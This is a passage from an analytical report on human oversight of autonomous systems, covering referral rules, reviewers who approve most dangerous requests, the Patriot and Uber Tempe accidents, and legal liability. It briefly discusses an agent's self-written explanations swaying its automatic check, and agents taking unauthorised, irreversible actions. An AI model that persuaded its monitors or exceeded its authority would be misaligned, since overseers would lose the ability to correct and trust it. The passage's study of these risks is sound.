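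The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review by a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the time as less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points.

The crew had the formal power to refuse, but little basis for doing so. The symbol showed them the computer's conclusion but not its uncertainty. Their only check, the missing reply, was also one of the computer's criteria for classifying missiles, so it wasn't independent evidence. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.

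Several other things could have corrected the mistake. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Narrower criteria based on Iraq's weapons might have excluded the Tornado. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

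Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer was likely to reclassify the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US investigators found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

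#### The F/A-18

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders left the Patriot system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. They wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. It shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

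The official summary gives a different account of the order to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command stated that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. It also said that two batteries and the centre had each mistaken the aircraft for a missile, and that each report made the others more confident. The three groups agreed, but they were reading similar equipment and hearing one another's conclusions.

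#### What the reviews recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had to engage nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually. The board called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, and for repairs to the identification system. The British inquiry's recommendations dealt mainly with the Tornado's transponder and better coordination of airspace.

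Hawley's team put more weight on expertise. The army's inquiry had criticised its training as "rote drills", and crews had little practice with ambiguous cases. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also eroded the skills officers needed to keep track of everything in the air.

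More human control did not solve the problem quickly. In 2006 the army tested new Patriot software together with a larger command post, meant to give the people making decisions a better picture of the situation. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. The problem is not limited to Patriot. In December 2024, a US cruiser shot down a friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and investigators concluded that its captain had lost track of the situation (Marine Corps Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025).

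### Can better referrals restore judgement?

Gillespie's scheme relies on the human getting few referrals, each with the options laid out, and being able to inspect any node and tighten its limits. The evidence supports some parts of this better than others.

Sending fewer referrals should help, since Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command more than three times as often early in a session as after 50 requests. But even at the start, they let about 83% of the dangerous commands through. Reviewers with a short queue have time to think but may still have no reason to doubt a request.

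People seem to think more carefully when they are asked to approve a whole plan rather than a single action. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. A plan states what the agent intends to do and in what order, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people may reject a plan that is clumsy or incomplete but not dangerous, though they do show that the same users are willing to reject what the agent proposes.

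The node that wants approval may also write the explanation for its request, so explanations need some care. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its automatic check reads a session, so that the agent's arguments can't influence the result. When Anthropic's engineers left in those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the check did worse on real cases of overstepping. People may be just as easy to persuade. A referral from the care robot should therefore start with what it recorded, such as three refusals and a pulse of 110, before any argument that the dose can wait.

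The second Patriot shooting shows that a human who tightens a limit needs to know exactly which action loosens it again. Putting the launchers on standby was the kind of restriction that Gillespie wants a human to be able to impose, and it held the missiles back until an officer lifted it. The officer apparently didn't realise that the same order both prepared the launchers and released them to fire. A separate command to fire would have given the officer the chance to check again before firing, which the commanders wanted.

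There is good evidence for inspecting lower nodes when this brings in independent information, as the wider air picture would have done for the Tornado's attackers. Inspection is less useful if the human sees only the same classification in more detail. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2026 study by Tang and colleagues of people overseeing agents that operate a computer screen. Close supervision helped them avoid manipulative web pages, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

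An organisation can measure how well its own reviewers do by planting an occasional false referral, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and counting how many the reviewers refuse. It should make sure that approving a false referral has no effect. If the reviewers refuse one in seven, the specifier should set the nodes' limits on the assumption that a human will approve the other six.

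## Why does the burden of safety fall on whoever writes the referral rule?

If reviewers miss most of the dangerous requests they receive, a system's safety depends heavily on the limits themselves. Gillespie concedes in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* that authorised power puts "the onus for safety on the person who specifies" which decisions a node must refer. The reasoning behind this sentence probably runs as follows:

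1. Every action a node could take lies either inside or outside its authorised power.
2. A node never takes an action outside its authorised power by itself. It stops and refers the decision.
3. If a node does harm and no human reviewed the action, that action must have been inside its authorised power.
4. The specifier decided which actions are inside.
5. The specifier therefore chose which dangers a human would see.

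The argument changes only slightly when the higher node is a machine. No human sees a referral that the machine approves, but the machine can approve it only because a specifier gave it that authority.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premises can fail in practice. Chiodo and colleagues use the fatal Uber crash of March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, as their example of trivial monitoring. The crash is a useful test of the premises because the car had something close to a referral rule for emergency braking.

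### The braking limit in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software could brake at up to 7 m/s², about 70% of gravitational acceleration, and could change its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision needed more than this, the design relied mainly on the human operator.

In such an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or the operator took over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If the car could still avoid the collision within its limits after the delay, it braked. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to lessen the impact.

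### Testing the premises

A node has to judge whether each action is inside or outside a limit using its own model of the world, which may be wrong. Uber's software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Each time, it stopped using the record of where she had been and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, so it did not detect a need to brake until shortly before the crash.

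The people who built the software were responsible for that error, but whoever wrote the referral rule could have planned for it. For example, a rule could make the car slow down whenever its classification of an object ahead changes three times in two seconds. This works even if the car never identifies the object correctly.

Enforcement can fail too. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on one account but never connected it to an automatic stop. The limit was sensible, and the fault lay with the people who built and ran the trading system.

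The argument also covers only harm that no human reviewed, and reviewers let harm through too. In the earlier example of a system with 10 dangerous decisions a day, the detector failed to refer 0.5 of them. A reviewer who caught 80% of the rest would still approve 1.9, so only about a fifth of the dangerous decisions that went ahead would have gone unreviewed. With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment, that share would be about 6%.

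Reviewers aren't necessarily to blame for the rest, because whoever writes the referral rule influences how much time and information they have. In Tempe, the software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent and that the braking it was permitted could not prevent it. The one-second delay used up most of the remaining time, so the operator was warned only 0.2 seconds before impact.

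*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) proposes four criteria for giving someone a responsibility. The responsibility should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with their other duties. The paper gives expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly as an example of an unrealistic demand. The late warning in Tempe required the operator to do this, although she should also have been watching the road. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show on her phone.

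The argument is about actions, but a node can also do harm by failing to act. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed to slow at a little over 8 m/s² to stop before it reached Herzberg. Many cars can do this on a dry road, but the limit didn't allow it. Gentler braking could still have reduced the impact speed, which was 39 mph. Volvo's own emergency braking system was also inactive while Uber's software was driving.

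This last objection adds to the specifier's burden. For every action the rule forbids, the specifier has to decide what the node should do until somebody answers.

### What stays with everyone else

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Gillespie's sentence suggests. The specifier chooses which dangers reach a human, if the node sorts its actions correctly and the limit holds. Other people are responsible for meeting those conditions and for what happens after a referral.

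| Who | Their part of the burden | What went wrong in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Specifier | What the node refers, how early, and what it does meanwhile | The rule left hard braking to the operator and delayed the warning |
| Builders | An accurate world model and a limit that works | The software lost track of the pedestrian's path |
| Operating company | Reviewers with enough time, training and support | Uber had one operator in the car instead of two, and rarely checked whether operators were paying attention |
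| Reviewer | Careful judgement of whatever arrives in time | The operator was looking at her phone |

Uber later dealt with several of these failures. It allowed automatic braking to reduce the severity of a crash, made the software take an object's earlier movements into account, put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time.

Giving the specifier more of the burden doesn't take an equal amount away from the others. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. By that definition, the braking limit, the lost tracking history and the operator's inattention could all be causes of the same death. Someone who caused an outcome is morally to blame only if they also had a real choice and could have foreseen the consequences.

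Porter and colleagues worry that the nearest human operator often becomes a "liability sink", taking the blame for other people's failures. The operator in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only person held criminally liable. Gillespie's statement is useful because it directs attention to decisions made long before the accident. But the person who writes the rule could become a liability sink too, if a company thinks its own responsibility ends once an engineer has signed the rule.

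### How often is the specification at fault?

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving control systems, describing 12 in detail and summarising the other 22. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentage of incidents whose primary cause arose at each stage of a system's life. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

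| Stage | Share of incidents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a typical specification failure. A site used its ordinary water supply for firefighting and had an alarm that sounded if the pressure fell, so that staff could make another supply available. When somebody shut off the water by mistake, the pressure trapped in the pipe stayed high and the alarm didn't sound. The alarm met its specification, which was to detect low pressure, but its designers had wanted it to detect a loss of supply.

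A referral rule can fail in the same way. The care robot's rule counts refusals because its specifier wants to know when a patient is in danger. If the patient accepts every tablet and hides it under a cushion, the robot counts no refusals and calls nobody.

With only 34 incidents, the true share attributable to specification could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%, even if the sample were random. It probably wasn't, because HSE used the case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. The analysis also doesn't show how often specifications fail, because it doesn't count the systems that worked. And specifications cover everything a control system should do, so the referral rule is only one part of them.

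The incidents are also old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis from its 1995 first edition, which was published long before machine learning was common in control systems. HSE says the findings remain valid despite advances in technology. There is good reason to expect this for specification errors, because engineers test a system against its specification, and the system can pass even if the specification is wrong.

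The figure for later changes is also relevant to authority limits, because people adjust those limits during operation. Specification and later changes together account for 22 of the 34 incidents. Knight Capital's loss would probably fall under later changes, since it began with an incomplete software update.

### What happens when there is no operator

The driver of an ordinary car can correct for a poor design by braking when something looks wrong, but a fully autonomous car has no driver to do this. Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) argue in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* that safety engineers then have a more direct responsibility for operational decisions. An engineer who sets a braking limit decides, perhaps months ahead, what the car will do about an unclear shape on a dark road.

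Ryan Conmy and colleagues at the University of York used Tempe to test whether ordinary safety analysis identifies everybody with such a responsibility. They drew a "bow-tie", a diagram with a dangerous event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left and the possible outcomes on the right. Between these are the barriers that should prevent the event or make its outcome less severe. Here the event was a pedestrian in the car's path, and the barriers included object detection, braking and the operator.

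The diagram explicitly named only Uber's self-driving unit, the operator and the emergency services. Ryan Conmy and colleagues then went through 17 findings from the NTSB's final report and listed who had a role in each. They classed 11 of the findings as causes of the accident. Six of these concerned Uber's unit, three concerned regulators and lawmakers, and one each concerned the operator and the pedestrian. (The count doesn't measure how much each cause contributed.)

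The bow-tie left out the regulators, the lawmakers and the company directors, whose pressure to deliver appeared in a separate study of the accident. Regulators are easy to miss because a bow-tie shows the barriers that exist, and Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests of automated cars. The second operator was also missing because Uber had already removed that person from the car. Ryan Conmy and colleagues think Uber should have explicitly justified the removal.

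This is a single case, and the researchers drew their diagram from the accident report, so they already knew what had gone wrong. Tempe is also an imperfect example of a system without an operator, because the car had one. The case still shows how design decisions can leave an operator with very little chance to help.

The researchers propose that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, should identify every role that contributes to each risk and show how people have reduced that contribution. For a referral rule, the safety case would record who chose each limit, who built the check, who provides the reviewers and who may change any of these.

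### What makes the rule hard to write

#### Circumstances that nobody planned for

A closed list protects against actions the specifier never thought of, because the node must refer them, but not against unforeseen circumstances that make a permitted action dangerous. In Tempe, driving along the lane at 45 mph was a permitted action, but the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB report quoted by Fortune (2019). The software didn't assign a goal, such as crossing the road, to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

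But Uber could have foreseen that people might cross the road there. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and four signs told pedestrians not to cross. Three months later, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along that stretch in a day, though a nearby concert may have raised the numbers. Whoever wrote the referral rule could have learned of the risk by visiting the route or asking the city why it had put up the signs.

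Whoever writes the rule will miss some circumstances, however careful they are. It helps to add general triggers that don't depend on recognising the situation, such as an object that the software cannot classify consistently or a prediction that keeps failing. These triggers cause more false alarms, which Uber's one-second delay was meant to avoid.

#### One rule with many authors

In practice, a rule usually has several authors, though Gillespie writes of "the person who specifies". For the care robot, a doctor might decide which drugs matter most, a lawyer what counts as consent, an engineer how long the robot waits between offers, and a manager how many nurses are on duty. Each may rely on an assumption that another has never confirmed. The engineer might expect a nurse to answer within ten minutes, while the manager has one nurse covering forty robots at night.

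It is hard to find out who is responsible in such cases, a difficulty political theorists call the "problem of many hands". The York analysis of Tempe, for example, often had to name Uber's whole unit because the public documents didn't identify the individuals. Gillespie wants an inquiry to be able to trace every action to an identifiable person or role-holder. For a referral rule, this is possible only if the company records who wrote each part and what they assumed.

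Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, offer a way to look for gaps before an accident. They diagram the people, machines and organisations involved, with their tasks, then use a set of prompts to ask how each task could go wrong. The prompts below are theirs, and the care robot examples are invented.

| Prompt | What it might reveal about the rule |
|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody has decided what the robot does if no nurse answers |
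| Conflict | The doctor wants a call after one refusal of insulin, but the manager's rule says three |
| Misassigned | A programmer has chosen how many refusals are medically safe |
| Overloaded | One nurse receives the alerts from forty robots |
| Late | The robot calls after the last safe time for the dose |
| Partial | The rule covers a patient who refuses but not one who is asleep |

When Ryan and colleagues applied the method to Tempe, they traced a chain from Uber's poor risk analysis to the software's performance, the late warning and the heavier burden on the operator. They acknowledge that they knew the outcome in advance, so they also tried the method on software they are developing to predict complications of diabetes, where they had no accident to guide them.

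#### Pressure to save time and money

Referrals have a cost that a company sees every day, while the harm they prevent may be rare. Suppose a company widens a node's limit so that 100 fewer decisions a day go to a £5 review, saving £500 a day (all figures here are invented). Suppose also that each of those decisions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing £10 million of harm that a reviewer would have prevented. The expected loss is £10,000 a day, twenty times the saving. But the harm happens only about once in 1,000 days, so the company has a 69% chance of getting through a year without it. A manager looking at the accounts for such a year would see only the saving, and might reasonably ask the specifier to widen the limit again.

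A company can also weaken the review behind a limit without changing the limit. Uber's braking limit was narrow, so the car relied on its operators in the worst emergencies. Yet in October 2017, five months before the crash, Uber cut the operators in each car from two to one, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber had simplified the operators' display so that one person could use it more easily, but the NTSB found that the switch to one operator still increased the demands on that person and removed a safeguard.

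Ryan and colleagues cite a study which found that Uber's self-driving unit was under pressure to deliver because of fears for its survival, and that some staff felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. Under those conditions, whoever writes the referral rule would find it hard to insist on a narrower limit or more reviewers, though the study doesn't show that deadlines caused the removal of the second operator or determined the braking limit.

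Porter and colleagues' fourth criterion applies here because an engineer who must deliver on time may have to choose between the deadline and safety. The usual remedy is to give the two duties to different people, so that the person responsible for the launch date cannot also approve a wider limit. IEEE Spectrum reports that Uber's unit had no safety manager and no formal safety plan, so it had no obvious person to refuse a wider limit.

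### Is one function in one node manageable?

Gillespie responds to the worry about the burden on whoever writes the specification by saying that, for a function within one node with defined authority, "implementation becomes a tractable problem". Designers would also need clear directions about local changes, regulations and upgrades. But implementation means building a node that follows the specification, and somebody still has to decide what the specification should contain.

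For some functions, that decision is manageable too. Suppose the care robot's arm may never press on anything with more than 20 newtons of force, roughly the weight of two litres of water (an invented limit). Engineers can measure the force, doctors can advise on what a frail person can withstand, and one specifier can understand the whole rule. If the arm reaches the limit, it can stop pushing. The same is true of many limits on speed, temperature and voltage near the bottom of the hierarchy, as long as stopping is safe. Higher up, the specifier has to define what is "reasonable", which is much harder.

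Uber's braking rule shows that a rule can be dangerous even when it covers only one function and uses exact numbers. Its two limits and one-second delay were easy to program, and the software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The rule was dangerous because it depended on correct classification of objects and an operator who could react in time, both of which were outside the braking function.

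In Gillespie's hierarchy, the braking function, the software that classifies objects and the operator could be separate nodes, each with its own specification. This division makes each specification easier to write, but somebody has to check what each one assumes about the others. The arm's force limit needs little such checking, because it protects the patient even if no nurse answers. The limit on refusals protects the patient only if somebody answers the robot's call in time, so whoever writes that limit also has to find out how many nurses are on duty at night.

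## Who answers in law for a badly set limit?

Suppose the care robot's referral rule allows too many refusals, and a patient goes without a heart drug overnight. A court or regulator might hold the robot's manufacturer answerable, or the care provider that leases it out, or the nurse who received the alert. Who is answerable depends on the field, the country and the type of liability. One party may have to compensate the patient while another faces prosecution. As of December 2026, several of the relevant laws are not yet fully in force.

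### Driving: before and after the car asks for help

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into six levels. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission drew heavily on SAE's vocabulary but did not tie their recommendations to any level. Their full report quotes SAE's own description of the scale as "technical rather than legal". The commissions thought people needed the levels to follow policy debates and compare countries, but not to decide who is responsible for a crash. Gillespie's reading that the levels are legally meaningless is therefore a little strong.

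The commissions wanted one clear threshold because people are bad at passively monitoring a machine. They argued that the law should not hold people accountable for failing to notice a problem once their attention has drifted from the road. A feature should therefore count as self-driving only if it is safe when nobody is watching. German law requires the user of such a car to respond to "obvious circumstances", and French law requires the user to respond to emergency vehicles. The commissions rejected both duties and proposed that the user need not act until the car prompts them to.

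Parliament adopted the threshold for Great Britain in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Someone in the driving seat of an authorised car is its "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is engaged. The car hands over control by issuing a "transition demand", which tells the user to take over within a set period. Under the Act, the user's criminal liability for the way the car drives depends on the timing of this handover.

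| Stage | Is the user liable for bad driving? |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | No |
| The car has issued a demand and the period is still running | No |
| The period has ended and the user has not taken over | Yes, unless the car fails to deal safely with the missed handover |
| The user has taken over | Yes, but not for the results of something the car did earlier, unless the user's own careless driving contributed |

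Suppose the period is 10 seconds, which the commissions say may be adequate, and a user wearing headphones misses the demand. If the car swerves into another lane when the period ends, the user is still protected. If it stops safely and the user leaves it blocking the road, the user could be liable for the obstruction. A user who claims immunity normally has to prove that the period had not ended, so the case may depend on the car's record of the demand.

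The operator in Tempe would not have had this protection. Uber employed her to watch the road, and under the Act a car is not travelling autonomously while somebody monitors it in order to intervene immediately.

While the car drives itself, responsibility lies mainly with the "authorised self-driving entity", the manufacturer or developer that put the car forward for approval. It must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the government can change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. An authorisation resembles authorised power because it lists each self-driving feature and the places and circumstances in which the feature may operate. A draft safety principle in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) requires a car to keep within those limits.

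The commissions preferred regulatory sanctions to prosecution because they wanted companies to learn from mistakes instead of hiding them. The criminal offences for companies therefore concern giving the government false information relevant to safety, or withholding such information when required to provide it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if the information would have revealed a greater risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured somebody.

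Individuals can be guilty of the basic offence along with the company. The regulations may require a company to nominate someone, with their consent, to be responsible for the information. If the company commits the offence, so does the nominated person, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager is guilty only if they consented to or connived in the offence. A company may therefore lose its authorisation for honestly choosing a bad braking limit, but its staff may go to prison if it conceals test results showing that the limit is bad.

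#### When nobody is in the driving seat

A journey with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems on the way. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* gives the example of an empty lorry that stops at night because it cannot resolve a situation. What happens next depends on the operator's control room and escalation procedures, whereas a driver would once have decided.

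The self-driving entity and the operator can be the same company. If they are separate, the commissions wanted the entity to set out what its vehicles need for safe operation, and the operator to show how it will provide this. If something like the San Francisco power cut happened in Britain, the entity would be mainly responsible for the rule that made cars ask for confirmation at dark signals, and the operator would be responsible for the shortage of people to answer. If the two compare requirements and plans beforehand, they should find any rule that depends on faster answers than the operator can give.

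Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates an injured person directly. The person does not have to identify which company was at fault or prove that anyone was.

Much of the 2024 Act still needs detailed rules. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves the safety principles, and techUK reported in October 2026, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, that officials still had to analyse the consultation responses. Those principles don't cover the handover to a user-in-charge, which the Department for Transport has left to other rules. Simmons & Simmons report in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* that the parts of the Act that provide a legal basis for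 automated taxi and bus services have started to take effect.

### Aviation: whoever can intervene is the pilot

Under current UK rules, a person who can intervene in a drone's flight is its remote pilot, even if software does all the flying. In its final report of May 2026, summarised in *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended keeping this definition. It also wants the remote pilot of a commercial flight to have the same responsibilities as the commander of a crewed aircraft.

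The rule for drones is almost the reverse of the rule for cars. A user-in-charge can take the wheel at any time but has immunity until the handover period ends. Because a remote pilot can take over, they have a pilot's duties throughout the flight, whether or not the drone signals for help. The Commission values this clear line, which ensures that an identifiable human is responsible. However, it could also turn remote pilots into the kind of liability sinks Porter and colleagues describe, especially if each pilot supervises many aircraft.

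The Commission recommends that if the regulator allows one person to supervise several aircraft, the law should confirm that this person can be the pilot of all of them. Suppose one pilot supervises six drones, and two of them each refer an urgent decision to the pilot at the same moment. The pilot has duties towards both flights but can attend to only one. The Commission accepts that such operations would need extra safeguards and leaves the details to the regulator.

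A flight is legally autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. Some of the pilot's responsibilities should then move to the operator, but the Commission thought it too early to say who should take on the rest. It was also cautious about flights that switch between remotely piloted and autonomous modes, which it found the industry had barely discussed. If the government permits them, the rules should specify the conditions for a switch and who is legally responsible before, during and after it.

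Compensation is simpler because aviation already has strict liability. An aircraft operator must pay for deaths and injuries to passengers, and for harm to people on the ground, even if it was not at fault. The Commission expects strict liability to continue for airlines that use remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft, although it says product liability for aircraft that rely on AI may need more work. None of these recommendations is law yet. The government is due to say within a year of publication which it accepts.

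### The EU: oversight duties and defective products

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people, including anyone who receives a referral from the system, must be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

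If the care robot counted as high-risk and its alert gave the nurse too little information to judge it, the manufacturer might have broken Article 14. If the nurse had no training in using the robot, the care provider might have broken Article 26. Neither article makes the nurse personally liable for a wrong approval, though other laws might.

A company also can't necessarily keep a system out of the high-risk category by having a human formally make the final choice. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes draft European Commission guidance that classifies systems used in employment decisions by how much they actually influence the decision. This is a sensible test because reviewers often approve whatever they receive.

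These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since July 2026, postponed them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure | An agent that assesses whether borrowers are creditworthy | 2 December 2027 |
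| Safety components, or products, that existing EU product law covers | A care robot that counts as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before the date set for it generally falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a manufacturer sells a robot in 2027 and later raises the number of refusals it tolerates from three to six, it isn't obvious whether that counts as a significant design change, though it could greatly change how often a human hears about a problem.

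The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if nobody was negligent. Its rules are due to apply through national laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective.

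A referral rule that leaves patients unsafe could be such a defect. The patient would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the harm. They would not have to show which engineer chose the number of refusals or that the engineer was careless. This removes one of the main obstacles to a claim, because the company usually holds the evidence of how it set its limits. If a separate firm supplied the faulty software as a component, the patient may be able to claim against that firm too.

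### Defence: judgement without a settled standard

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so armed forces rely on the law of war and their own policies. The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, compared several of these policies in a 2026 article.

| Country | Main policy | Standard for human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
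| United Kingdom | Joint Service Publication 936, November 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Australia | Defence AI Policy, March 2026 | Lawful use, agreed values and proportionate controls, with no specific standard yet for acting on an AI's recommendation |

The US directive covers both designers and commanders. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise judgement. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from its operator, which is in effect a referral rule. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must also use appropriate care and obey the law of war. The directive doesn't settle who is to blame if a careful commander relies on a limit that the designers set badly.

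British policy includes both "appropriate human oversight" and a wider commitment to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but Australia was not among them. The Cove describes the policies as closely related, with the same legal basis. Whichever phrase a country uses, its commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

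The word "appropriate" lets a navy apply different standards to a missile defence system and a planned air strike. But it gives a designer little help in deciding which attacks the system must refer. These policies are also internal instructions, so they direct staff but don't give victims a right to compensation.

The article describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. An ally's AI system has recommended the target, and a legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander didn't build or review the system and cannot fully audit it. The ally may have designed the system's limits to meet its own standard, but the commander still answers under Australian law.

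The relevant legal doctrine is command responsibility, set out in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires commanders to prevent and punish violations by the people under them. The doctrine is hard to apply when the mistake began with a limit that an engineer in another country wrote, because the engineer is not the commander's subordinate and the commander may have had no way to learn of the mistake.

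An article in The Cove proposes that the legal officer should ask whether the target would be lawful on evidence independent of the AI. It also suggests that Australia should repeat its legal review of a system when somebody updates or replaces the underlying model. A limit that was safe with one model may be unsafe with the next, particularly if it depends on the model's confidence. The article argues for new procedures and is not an official statement of Australian policy.

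### AI agents: exceeding authority without being an agent

The law of agency has long dealt with people who exceed the authority they were given. Blycha and colleagues describe the main kinds of authority. A principal, the person for whom the agent acts, may grant actual authority expressly, or the circumstances may imply it. Ostensible authority arises when the principal leads an outsider to believe the agent is authorised and the outsider reasonably relies on that belief.

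Suppose a company tells its travel manager never to accept a new fare more than £200 above the old one, but tells an airline that the manager handles all its bookings. If the manager accepts a fare £260 higher, the company will probably have to pay it, because the airline could not have known about the limit. The company may then have a claim against the manager for disobeying instructions.

Software cannot take the manager's place in this arrangement because only a person, meaning a human or an organisation such as a company, can be an agent in law. In *AI and the Law* (2025), the Law Commission said that many of the legal problems with AI arise partly because it has no legal personality. The Commission discussed granting AI systems some form of personality as a potentially radical reform, but doubted that existing systems were advanced enough to justify it. Blycha and colleagues also object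 that courts have no obvious way to punish software.

Courts have attributed what software does to the company using it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements to a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for them. In *Quoine v B2C2*, an exchange cancelled deals that trading software had made at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the deals were binding, although no human had approved them individually.

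The Singapore court also had to decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. Since the software had no knowledge in the legal sense, the majority considered what its programmer had known. The programmer's state of mind helped decide the company's rights, but it did not make the programmer liable. A dissenting judge objected to attributing a programmer's earlier intentions to a program when it trades. The objection is stronger for an AI agent that chooses actions its programmer never considered.

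A supplier may also be liable. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The alleged agent was the company, a legal person, and not its software.

Blycha and colleagues argue that companies cannot excuse an agent's overreach by calling it unpredictable. In negligence law, it is usually enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it happened was not. Published cases of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions make that kind of harm foreseeable. A director who approves an agent without limiting its authority, or without a way to revoke it, would then find it hard to claim reasonable care. This reading of existing case law is persuasive, but courts have yet to apply it widely to AI agents.

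#### Credentials that name a responsible person

Even if the law is clear, a business dealing with an agent may not know whom it acts for or what it may do. In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues proposed an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" to address this. An independent register would link an agent to at least one identified human or company. Machine-readable legal terms would set out the agent's permissions, and software would check each act against them. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority.

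*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a smaller version built on an existing web standard for digital credentials. A human owner gives one agent a credential that lists its permissions and how long they last. For example, Alice might let an agent change her domestic flights, for up to £200 extra, until Friday. The credential then expires, but she can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves.

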